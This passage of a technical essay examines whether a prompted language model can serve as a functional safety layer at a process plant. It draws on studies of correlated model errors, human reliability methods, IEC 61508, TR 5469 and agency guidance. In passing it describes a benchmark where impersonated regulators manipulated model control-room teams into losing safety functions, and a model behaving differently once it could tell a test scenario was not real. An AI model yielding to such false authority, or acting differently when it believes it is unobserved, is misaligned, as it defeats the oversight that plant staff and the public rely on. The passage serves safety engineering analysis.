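About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Two programs with that mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and even the most experienced real-time programmer made mistakes that others had made.

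Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem. They said that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI coding agents instead of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest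 circle containing them.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can outvote a bad one. Voting could not correct the shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

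The tank's model would answer each request afresh, unlike a program, whose faults stay the same once it is written. Evidence from models that judge or answer directly is therefore closer to the tank's situation, though none of it comes from a plant.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language models used as judges were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between the errors of different models was 0.24. Two copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. If two layers each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

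P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.24, both models fail on about 1.4 per cent of hazardous requests, close to the result of assuming a β of 0.2. The checker misses 5 per cent of all hazardous requests but 28 per cent of those the first model has already got wrong, which are the only ones where the checker can make a difference. With the two copies of one model, it would miss about 40 per cent of these. To meet the tank's target, it could miss only 2 per cent of them, so it would have to do better on the requests the first model gets wrong than on hazardous requests overall.

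Voting among many models is also weakened by shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a rule that let any model veto a wrong answer could in principle catch most errors. But all 15 models got the remaining 1.6 per cent wrong, which would almost never happen if they failed independently. In a plant, a veto rule would also let the most restrictive model block harmless requests.

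*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making layers different. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers measured the improvement from a vote of five as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

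| How the five programs were chosen | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same prompt style | 42% |
| Different prompt styles | 44% |

Changing the model helped, but changing the prompt style made almost no difference, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. This weakens the case for using differently worded prompts as independent layers. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the allowed range, where a safety function may have to work. No combination beat the best single model. The twelve models didn't include the largest commercial ones, so newer systems might do better.

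It is unclear whether progress in AI will make models' errors more or less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors on multiple-choice questions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code.

### Three layers that must all hold

A design can also have several layers, none of which backs up the others. In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single check can make an AI agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water to any who need it.

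A user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's wishes, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. An operational layer then checks whether the robot may work in current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force and prevents collisions.

The paper gives illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. It defines "safe" to mean that all three succeed, so adding a layer adds another way to fail. The table compares the paper's results with those the same figures would give for three redundant layers, any one of which could stop the accident.

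| Assumption | Calculation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All must succeed, worst case | 1 − (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2) | 23% |
| All must succeed, independent | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 21% |
| All must succeed, with earlier layers helping later ones | 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 14% |
| Any one is enough, independent | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 | 0.04% |

In the third row, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer removes some plans that the later layers would have handled badly. Even then, the system fails more often than its weakest layer. Multiplying the three layers' failure rates would give 0.04 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

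Shared failures also have opposite effects in the two designs. If the layers of a chain tend to fail on the same occasions, fewer occasions go wrong in total, so assuming independence overestimates the risk. The paper makes this point about a language model that several layers share. For redundant layers, assuming independence underestimates the risk, so the paper's reassurance does not apply to a model and its checker.

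Some of the paper's arithmetic also needs correcting. It presents 0.830 as a lower bound on the probability of safety, but its exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. The 0.830 figure is an upper bound, because it adds back the overlap between each pair of failures but doesn't correct for cases where all three fail. The paper also calls both 0.826 and 0.857 exact. They differ because the example's inputs are inconsistent. The conditional figures imply that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3 per cent of the time, while the other calculation uses 2 per cent. The argument for checking different things at different times doesn't depend on these numbers.

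### Which differences help?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula extends naturally to two layers of different kinds. If a(x) and b(x) are their failure probabilities on request x, then

P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same requests are hard for both layers, and negative if one layer tends to succeed where the other fails. Two well-chosen layers could therefore fail together less often than two independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that Littlewood and Miller's theory, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's work, allows for this.

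Using a second model from a different supplier is weak evidence that its errors have a low covariance with the first model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that suppliers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. In the experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the original judge with a second-stage auditor raised the score by 10 points where their errors were least alike and by 3 where they were most alike. The comparison covers only six arrangements, but it suggests that engineers should choose a checker by measuring which errors it shares with the first model.

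If both models read the same conversation, a level in litres or a false claim of approval can mislead both. The plant could instead give the checker only the proposed command and a percentage reading from its own level transmitter. The checker would then be unaffected by the first model's trouble with litres and wouldn't see the operator's claims. Withholding the conversation helps only if the checker gets the machine's state instead, which the guard models in the Singapore study lacked.

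**Other technology.** Once the checker receives only a command and a percentage, it doesn't need to understand language, so an action check written in ordinary code could do the job. That code can have faults, but they have little in common with a language model's misreadings. A wrong limit in the specification would still defeat every layer that applies it.

Kim, Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions about robots in a February 2026 position paper, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They say a guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. Their design uses separate channels, such as extra sensors, to assess risk. A decision gate can then reject an unsuitable plan, and an action gate limits the robot's movements whatever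 plan it is following.

They also show why adding more vetoes doesn't always make a robot safer. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate forbids hot objects near children, the robot freezes while still holding the pan. In their preferred design, the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it a metre from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and steer it to a safer place to put the pan down.

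Kim and colleagues allow some guardrails to use large AI models, because judging a plan can require understanding its context. But they warn that models from different sources may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and may therefore fail in the same ways. They call for measuring this shared risk to show when such a guardrail is worth having.

The tank's engineers could begin by giving the first model 1,000 realistic hazardous requests. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, it would get about 50 wrong, and the engineers could count how many of those the checker caught. Even if the checker caught all 50, it might still miss up to about 6 per cent of such failures, by the same statistics as the zero-failure rule. The pair's joint failure rate could then be as high as 0.3 per cent, three times the tank's limit.

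Better models would leave even fewer failures to compare. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability. The plant can avoid the assumption by testing the model and its checker together as one system, which again requires 2,995 realistic requests without a wrong opening. An analyst would then have a single measured PFD for the pair and should count the pair as one layer.

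## Operators following procedures earn credit, so why not a model?

Suppose the plant had no language model, and anyone who wanted the inlet valve open had to phone a colleague in the control room. The colleague would have written instructions to check the level and refuse if it was above 90 per cent. People forget rules, misread screens and give in to friends, yet process plants rely on them. In layer of protection analysis, a trained operator's response to an alarm can be assigned a PFD of 0.1, equivalent to a risk reduction factor of 10. If a model would break the rule less often than the colleague, it seems inconsistent to credit the colleague and not the model.

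### How an operator's response earns credit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats operators as part of the safety system when a safety function depends on their actions. In its guidance, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail on one demand in 10. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim a failure rate of one in 100 at best.

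The usual credit for an operator is limited to a risk reduction factor of 10, where SIL 1 begins. If a company claims more, the alarm and the operator's response become a safety instrumented system and have to meet IEC 61511, according to HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains what a plant must do to earn even that much credit for an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL). An alarm or reading has to show the operator that something is wrong. The operator must then have more than five minutes to deal with it from the control room, or more than ten if the job means going out into the plant. The plant must write a short guide for each response and train everyone who might be on shift, including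 holiday cover. It must also run drills, keep the results and audit them.

Too many alarms can defeat this arrangement. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of them for five hours before the explosion there in 1994, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

The operator must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. Bridges and colleagues give no credit when the person who made the mistake also has to correct it, because the tiredness, distraction or faulty instruction behind the mistake may still be there. Independence is hard to show even for people, because operators control the process as well as protecting it. An HSE (2016) presentation calls demonstrating their independence "problematic".

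The evidence from drills is limited. Bridges and colleagues report results from three companies, where a supervisor typically handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The companies ran 98 drills without a failure, but these covered 12 different responses, with only 5 to 12 drills each. By the zero-failure rule, 12 drills without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 22 per cent, and five show only that it is below 45 per cent.

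Pooling all 98 drills lowers the limit to 3 per cent, or 6 per cent after the doubling the paper recommends because real emergencies are more stressful. Pooling makes sense only if the operators are much alike and so are the alarms. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm.

### Estimating human error

When a plant has too few drills, an analyst can estimate the error probability instead. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) provided tables for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst splits a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. A lecture slide from Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) gives some of the values. People pick the wrong control from a group of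 identical, labelled ones 3 times in 1,000. Under stress, they turn a control the wrong way half the time if it works opposite to how people expect.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker, because it starts from the task as a whole. The analyst chooses one of nine general kinds of task, each with a base error probability, and then picks from a list of conditions that make errors more likely. If a condition can multiply errors by at most m, and the analyst judges that a share a of its full effect applies, the base value is multiplied by

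1 + a × (m − 1)

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, work through an example. Following a procedure to change the state of a system, with some checking, has a base value of 0.003. Inexperience can triple the errors, and the analyst judges that 40 per cent of this effect applies, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. Having to unlearn an opposite technique multiplies errors by 6, and misjudging the risk by 3.4. The result is

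0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 ≈ 0.11

The review gives a range of 0.07 to 0.58 for this result, but the bounds it lists for the base value would give about 0.03 to 0.33. Both ranges include 0.1, so the analyst can't tell whether this operator should be credited with a PFD of 0.1.

These methods have some empirical support. In a 1997 test that Bell and Holroyd describe, 30 assessors estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true values the researchers knew. The estimates from THERP, HEART and a third method all correlated significantly with the true values, and no method beat the others. But the assessors were not very consistent. With HEART, two people can reach very different answers for the same task, because they have to judge how far each condition applies and may count the same problem twice.

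Bridges and colleagues use a related method that also takes account of practice. They start from 0.0008, the lowest error probability they allow, and multiply it by a factor that depends on n, the number of times a year that an operator practises or carries out the response:

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1,000)²

An operator who practises once a year has an error probability of about 0.022. The analyst then multiplies this by factors for conditions such as stress and fatigue. If the procedures are 75 per cent accurate or less, the factor is 20, which raises the probability to 0.44. This is well above the limit of 0.1, so the operator earns no credit. The paper describes that level of accuracy as normal for the process industry, so many plants that claim credit for their operators may not qualify for it.

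### The case for equal treatment

The best argument for crediting a model is that operators earn credit without anyone examining their brains. An assessor can't trace an operator's refusal to particular neurons any more than a model's refusal to particular weights. Operators can also do things the job doesn't require, misunderstand English and follow bad advice. Plants deal with this by controlling working conditions and monitoring results, and they could do the same with a model.

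They also accept quite modest evidence of operators' reliability. Bridges and colleagues let a plant claim a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 without any calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the action worked. Their best figures for people are about one mistake in 100 steps when following a procedure, and one in 10 or slightly better when diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm. The tasks in IH-Benchmark are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-5.4's failure rate of 2.2 per cent is clearly within the range of these human figures.

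Researchers have also put models in the operator's role. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios, such as failed pumps and lost cooling. Without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop. Three small models, whose proposed actions had to pass a check first, reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the kind of check. In four scenarios, no single action available to the models would have worked.

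The models reduced stops by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6, short of the operator's factor of 10. But these were small models, and the study compared them with no intervention, not with human operators. Results also depended on how the models' actions were checked. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops on its own, 7 with rule-based checks and 15 when a language model judged its actions. The simulated plant also kept 11 independent safety functions that no model could bypass, so the models were protecting production more than people.

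### Can a model meet the same conditions?

A model answers in seconds, so it easily meets the time limit. This is an advantage because time pressure makes people about 11 times more likely to err, according to *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016).

A model can also have a clear signal and a written procedure, since software can add the level reading to every request and the prompt is the procedure. Industry guidance that HSE cites calls for responses that are simple, obvious and invariant. "Refuse above 90 per cent" meets that standard, but the rule about not starting the mixer if anyone might be inside does not, because it requires a fresh judgement each time. Bridges and colleagues give people no credit for responses that require them to diagnose a new kind of fault. Treating models the same way would therefore deny credit for much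 of what makes prompts attractive.

Operators' training is harder for a model to match. The supplier trained the model, mostly for other purposes, and the plant has no record showing that the model learned this response. Drills would have to make up for that, and the plant can run 2,995 of them in a day, 30 times as many as the three companies managed together.

Drills also give people practice, though. In the formula above, practicing 12 times a year instead of once cuts the error probability from 0.022 to 0.005. Drills don't change a model's weights, so they measure its reliability without improving it.

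People and models may also behave differently when they can tell that a situation isn't real. Bridges and colleagues double an operator's error rate to allow for this. For Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's blackmail simulation, the difference was more than eightfold. A request for a valve is unlikely to produce a difference that large, but a plant would have little basis for assuming a factor of only 2.

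A model should be easier to audit than an operator, because a plant can log every input and command exactly, while an operator's account of a night shift depends on memory. The model's written reasoning is less trustworthy than the logs, because the model's answers can contradict it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Independence is the condition a model is most likely to fail. A model that only rules on operators' requests can meet it, but companies often want the model to run the process as well. A model that checks its own proposals is like an operator who has to correct their own mistake. In a plant with human operators, someone else can do the check, but a second copy of the model would share many of the first one's errors.

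For a single request, a team whose members fail on 5 per cent of requests on average is no safer than a model that fails on 5 per cent, because only one operator answers the phone at a time. Identical copies matter more when the same request comes back. If one operator misreads litres as a percentage, the next shift may get it right, but the model will probably repeat the mistake on every shift and at every plant that uses it. A company with 50 such tanks could then have many failures in the week it installs a new display.

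Text from outsiders is a further problem. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear control room in which language models played all five members of the operating team. Attackers posing as regulators, managers or suppliers sent up to ten messages in a session. Four leading models each faced the same 149 sessions. Depending on the model, between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function, even though a rule-based system had to approve high-impact actions.

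People fall for false authority and urgency too, and NRT-Bench has no human team for comparison, so it doesn't show that models are easier to fool. But an attacker can't rehearse on the operator on duty, whereas they can test messages on another copy of a model until one works and then send it to every plant that uses that model. No session in the benchmark defeated all four models, while about a third defeated at least one, so an attacker would gain a good deal from knowing which model a plant uses. The messages were fixed in advance, and ones tailored to each model might have succeeded more often.

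Updating a model is like changing staff. A new operator earns no credit until they have trained and passed the drills, and a plant could apply the same rule to each new version of a model. But the plant always knows when a new operator arrives, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can replace it overnight at every plant at once. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists managing a model's lifecycle among the constraints on using one in a plant, and uses an external validator to check every action the model proposes.

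The most important difference may be how much engineers already know about the way people fail. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers for evidence on the conditions in HEART. Only 180 met their criteria, but those largely supported the original list. The worst condition on it, being unfamiliar with the task, multiplies errors by 17. Because of this knowledge, a plant can draw conclusions from a few dozen drills. In the invented figures for the tank, changing the unit from percentages to litres multiplied the model's errors by 5,000. Engineers have no comparable list for language models, so they can't yet say which changes are harmless and which greatly increase errors, as the change to litres did.

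### How much is a lack of fatigue worth?

HEART also gives a rough estimate of how much never getting tired reduces errors. Bell and Williams estimate that people make about 1.2 times as many errors for every 24 hours of lost sleep, and 2.4 times as many at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. An operator who has missed a night's sleep and is working at 3 a.m. would make about 2.9 times as many errors as a rested one at 4 p.m. Distraction can multiply errors by up to 4, and boredom by 1.4.

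Bridges and colleagues assign a factor of 20 to extreme fatigue, such as working more than 17 hours in a day, so the benefit could be much larger at a badly run plant. At a well-run plant, a factor of about 3 is useful but far smaller than the factor of 100 needed to get from an operator's usual PFD of 0.1 to the tank's target of 0.001.

Like a tired operator, a model also tends to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that agents with a memory that lasts between tasks commit more safety violations as the memory builds up. Unlike a tired operator, a model can start afresh at once if the plant clears its conversation and memory, but this also removes any useful information they held.

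### Instructions rank below engineered protection

Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls to rank protective measures from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, replacing it with a lesser one, engineered protection such as guards and interlocks, procedures and training, and personal protective equipment. Procedures rank low because they work only if someone follows them every time. A prompt likewise works only if the model follows it every time, so it belongs with procedures even though it runs on a computer. In its guidance on control systems, HSE also advises designers to "favour simple technological solutions rather than complex ones".

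Bridges and colleagues likewise recommend engineered protection wherever a human error would have unacceptable consequences. The table gives some of their examples.

| Protection | How it works | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented permissive | A valve can't open unless a measurement is within its allowed range | 10 to 100 |
| Spring-closing valve | The valve shuts when the operator lets go of the lever | 10 to 100 |
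| Captive key | The key that frees one valve stays locked in place until another valve is in a safe position | 100 |
| Swing elbow | A movable piece of pipe can connect to only one line at a time | 1,000 |

The first of these, set to the tank's level, is an action check that would do the prompt's job at least as well as an operator could, and up to ten times better. Such devices needn't be expensive; the paper puts a captive key at $500 to $1,000. Human responses are still useful where a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and a model might be useful there for the same reason.

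Treating a model like an operator could therefore justify a PFD of 0.1 at most, the same limit IEC 61511 sets for an ordinary control system. The hazardous request would have to come from outside the model, and outsiders would have to be unable to put text into its input. The plant would also have to fix the model's version and drill it on realistic requests. A PFD of 0.1 takes only 29 independent drills without a failure, or 59 if the plant doubles the error rate as it would for people. Even with this credit, the tank would still overflow once a century, which is 100 times too often.

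A plant might do better to keep the human colleague and add the model as a second check. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI system can improve safety this way, as long as its errors differ from those of the people it works with. If the colleague and the model each failed independently on one request in 10, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years, still ten times too often. The colleague would also have to decide without seeing the model's answer. Someone who expects the model to catch mistakes may stop checking the level, and the plant could then count the two as only one layer.

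## What do standards and official guidance say about language models in safety functions?

A plant operator who wanted to count a prompt as a safety control would have to persuade an assessor, who would start with the published standards. Most of the rules in these standards are older than today's language models. A standard that doesn't mention language models neither approves nor forbids them, so the assessor has to distinguish omission from explicit exclusion. The relevant documents also range from binding law to voluntary advice.

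### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC (2010) published the current edition of the standard's software part, IEC 61508-3, more than twelve years before ChatGPT appeared. Its tables rate software techniques at each SIL. They give no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and mark it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the technique after explaining the reasons during safety planning and getting the assessor's agreement. The row also covers only the use of AI to help a running system predict and correct faults, whereas the tank's prompt is used to decide whether a valve may open. An assessor could reasonably apply the same caution to the prompt, but the row doesn't cover that use. The tank's target also falls within SIL 1, where the table doesn't advise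 against using AI even for fault correction. The standard's general rules for software are a much bigger obstacle to a prompt than this entry.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Voting on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software requirements) closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entries, which still list both as in development. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

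The fault-correction row may change. The committee was reviewing it in 2024, in line with the work of the international committee on AI standards. The new edition will also sort AI software into "technology classes", a scheme from a separate technical report.

### Technology classes and usage levels

That report is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known by its number, TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

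TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can be part of the safety function, ordinary safety functions can protect equipment that an AI system controls, or engineers can use AI to help design a safety function. In the tank example, counting the prompt as a safety control would be the first way, and relying on the trip would be the second.

The report notes that established functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. That passage doesn't name those standards, so a plant would have to check the ones for its own industry.

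To help engineers decide which rules could apply, the report grades each use of AI by how much it can affect the safety function. The table adds an example for the tank at each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | The plant relies on the model to keep the valve closed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make automatic decisions | The model looks for signs that the trip's level switch is failing |
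| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | The model helps engineers to write the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The model's refusals reduce how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The model answers questions from a copy of the plant's records |

The tank's prompt is at level A1 because its failure is critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The tank can't meet its overflow target unless the prompt achieves its own target of 1 in 1,000. If the plant relied on the prompt less, so that its failure wasn't critical, the prompt could be at level C. The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, as the model does to the trip.

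To move the prompt to level C, the plant would need other safeguards that meet the target even if the model opens the valve on every hazardous request. At ten such requests a year, the safeguards could miss only one in 100,000. TR 5469 suggests this kind of redesign for AI that engineers can't test adequately, because separating the hazard from the AI's influence turns the use into level C.

The second part of the scheme classifies the technology. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when the report came out.

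Parts of the same product can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, because a reviewer can check their code, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. A language model is a deep learning model, so Class II and Class III are the likely possibilities for the tank.

### Is a prompted model Class II or Class III?

The case for Class II would rest on testing. TR 5469 gives four criteria for the data that developers use to train and test a model:

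- The data include every dangerous scenario that the hazard analysis found.
- The test data cover all reasonable variations of each scenario.
- The test data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the system.
- The model's results stay stable across inputs that a person would treat as the same case.

The invented fault with litres would violate the last of these criteria, since 95 per cent full means the same thing to an operator in either unit. A plant could write tests for all four, and could improve its chances of meeting them by restricting how operators phrase their requests. But it doesn't control a general-purpose model's training data and usually can't inspect it. The prompt was written after the model was trained, so the supplier could not have chosen the data with this tank's hazards in mind.

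The report also describes models whose learned parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse or verify, and calls their use in safety systems a major challenge. Large language models clearly fit this description, so Class III seems the safer assumption for a general-purpose model with a prompt. However, the report has no separate entry for such models, and an assessor could disagree.

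The choice of class matters at levels A1 to C. There, a Class II model needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to put together from existing standards and additional methods, while a Class III model has no known route. At level D, engineers can apply the ideas in existing standards to a model of any class, because the model cannot affect the safety function.

The scheme has no method for a Class III model even at level C, where nobody depends on the model. This has little practical effect if the plant's engineers claim no risk reduction from the model and design the other safeguards assuming that it always fails.

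TR 5469 leaves some room for a different conclusion about Class III. In a passage on statistical evaluation, it says that nobody can put a hard upper limit on a model's error rate, but that tests can support a confidence interval if their inputs are similar enough to those the model receives in use. It allows engineers to consider such figures when they justify using Class II or Class III technology. The tank's 2,995 failure-free tests could therefore be part of that justification, though TR 5469 doesn't suggest that they would be enough.

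The passage also recommends giving rare but severe events a larger share of the test data, in proportion to their risk. This would help the plant find the fault with litres, but the tests would no longer follow the operational profile, so the engineers would have to correct for the extra cases before calculating a PFD.

At levels A to C, the example scheme also restricts learning to the development stage. On a literal reading, a model with fixed weights meets this condition. But if the model keeps a memory between tasks, its behaviour can still change, and a cautious assessor might treat that memory as learning in service. The plant could avoid the dispute by clearing the memory after each request.

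### From guidance to requirements

ISO and IEC are replacing the technical report with a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements as well as guidance. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is an early text that national bodies can still change substantially.

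The new series comes from a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists. According to BSI's notice, Part 3 applies to all types of AI technology unless the text states otherwise, and it includes specific details on machine learning. Language models are therefore within its scope, but the finished specification may still not contain a method that a prompted model can pass.

The next edition of IEC 61508 depends on this unfinished work. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software and, in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440, to Class II software. It mentions Class III only in a note, which allows engineers to assign a SIL to the hardware that runs such software. A plant could then run a model with no SIL on a computer suitable for SIL 2. A supplier could truthfully advertise the computer's rating, but that rating would not be evidence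 that the model obeys its prompt.

The draft of Part 3 is less clear. Its scope lists Class II and Class III together as software the standard applies to, without the condition in Part 1, and a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. Read alone, this wording could bring a Class III model within the standard. But according to IEC's list of changes, the 2025 draft addresses AI only by referring to outside guidance, so the standard would still provide no method for such a model. The published edition may resolve the difference between the two parts.

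If the wording of Part 1 is kept, leaving out Class III will have nearly the same effect as banning SIL claims for such a model. The plant could still install the model, because a standard doesn't prohibit what is outside its scope, but it couldn't use IEC 61508 to justify relying on the model.

Some changes in the new edition would affect prompts whatever their class. IEC's summary of Part 3 lists new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken, and a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems. A prompt treated as configuration data might come under that guidance, although the annex is informative (not mandatory) and its section headings refer to configurable parameters, not to instructions in English.

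The draft of Part 1 also excludes any single system that can meet the tolerable risk by itself and needs less integrity than SIL 1. A prompt that only had to prevent a minor nuisance might be excluded. The tank's prompt wouldn't be, because its target is within SIL 1 and it can't meet the tolerable risk without the trip.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800. A publicly available specification (PAS) lets a standards body issue requirements before it has agreed a full international standard. The document's contents list (ISO, 2024) includes requirements for conformity and a section on applying ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, to AI systems. A manufacturer can therefore claim to conform to ISO/PAS 8800, but not to a purely informative report such as TR 5469.

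ISO is expanding this work into a series. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed a proposed first part on definitions and concepts. A project for a second part, on general requirements, followed in October. ISO says these requirements are independent of the AI technology and the application, and that later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

General requirements of this kind don't exclude language models or give them special treatment. A carmaker that wanted to rely on a prompt would have to show that the model's errors could not make the vehicle behave unacceptably, and the absence of a ban would not count as evidence of that.

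### Advice for industrial plants

The most direct official statement about language models comes from cybersecurity agencies. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, for example at a water treatment works or chemical plant.

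The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They define "safety" throughout as functional safety, so the sentence is not about offensive text or data protection. The advice would apply to the tank's prompt if the plant relied on the prompt to prevent an overflow.

They give two main reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can produce plausible but false information that misleads operators. They say the results could include unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and failures that spread because automated actions are closely linked.

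Other parts of the guidance support the same conclusion. Attackers can use prompt injection to bypass safety measures, a risk that Britain's NCSC, one of the nine agencies, attributes to the way models process text. Changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Engineers may be unable to explain a model's decision well enough to correct an error or satisfy an auditor. A lower failure rate would address the first of the two main reasons, but engineers might still be unable to explain the model's decisions.

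The guidance is voluntary. The sentence about safety decisions appears in one row of a table of risks, with no acceptable failure rate that a better model could meet and no procedure for granting exceptions. "Almost certainly" allows for an unusual case, but a company that relied on this wording would have to explain to its regulator, and perhaps to a court after an accident, why it had gone against the advice of nine government agencies.

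The agencies accept some uses of language models in industry. In their overview of typical uses, predictive machine learning works close to the equipment, for example detecting early signs of a fault, while language models usually work in the business network, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. A model that only read exported data could not open the tank's valve, so it would be at or near level D in TR 5469.

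### Failsafes and human involvement

Where AI does affect equipment, CISA and its partners want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise companies to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI system, and to include AI failures in existing safety procedures. They also suggest asking suppliers for contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and for notice if a supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

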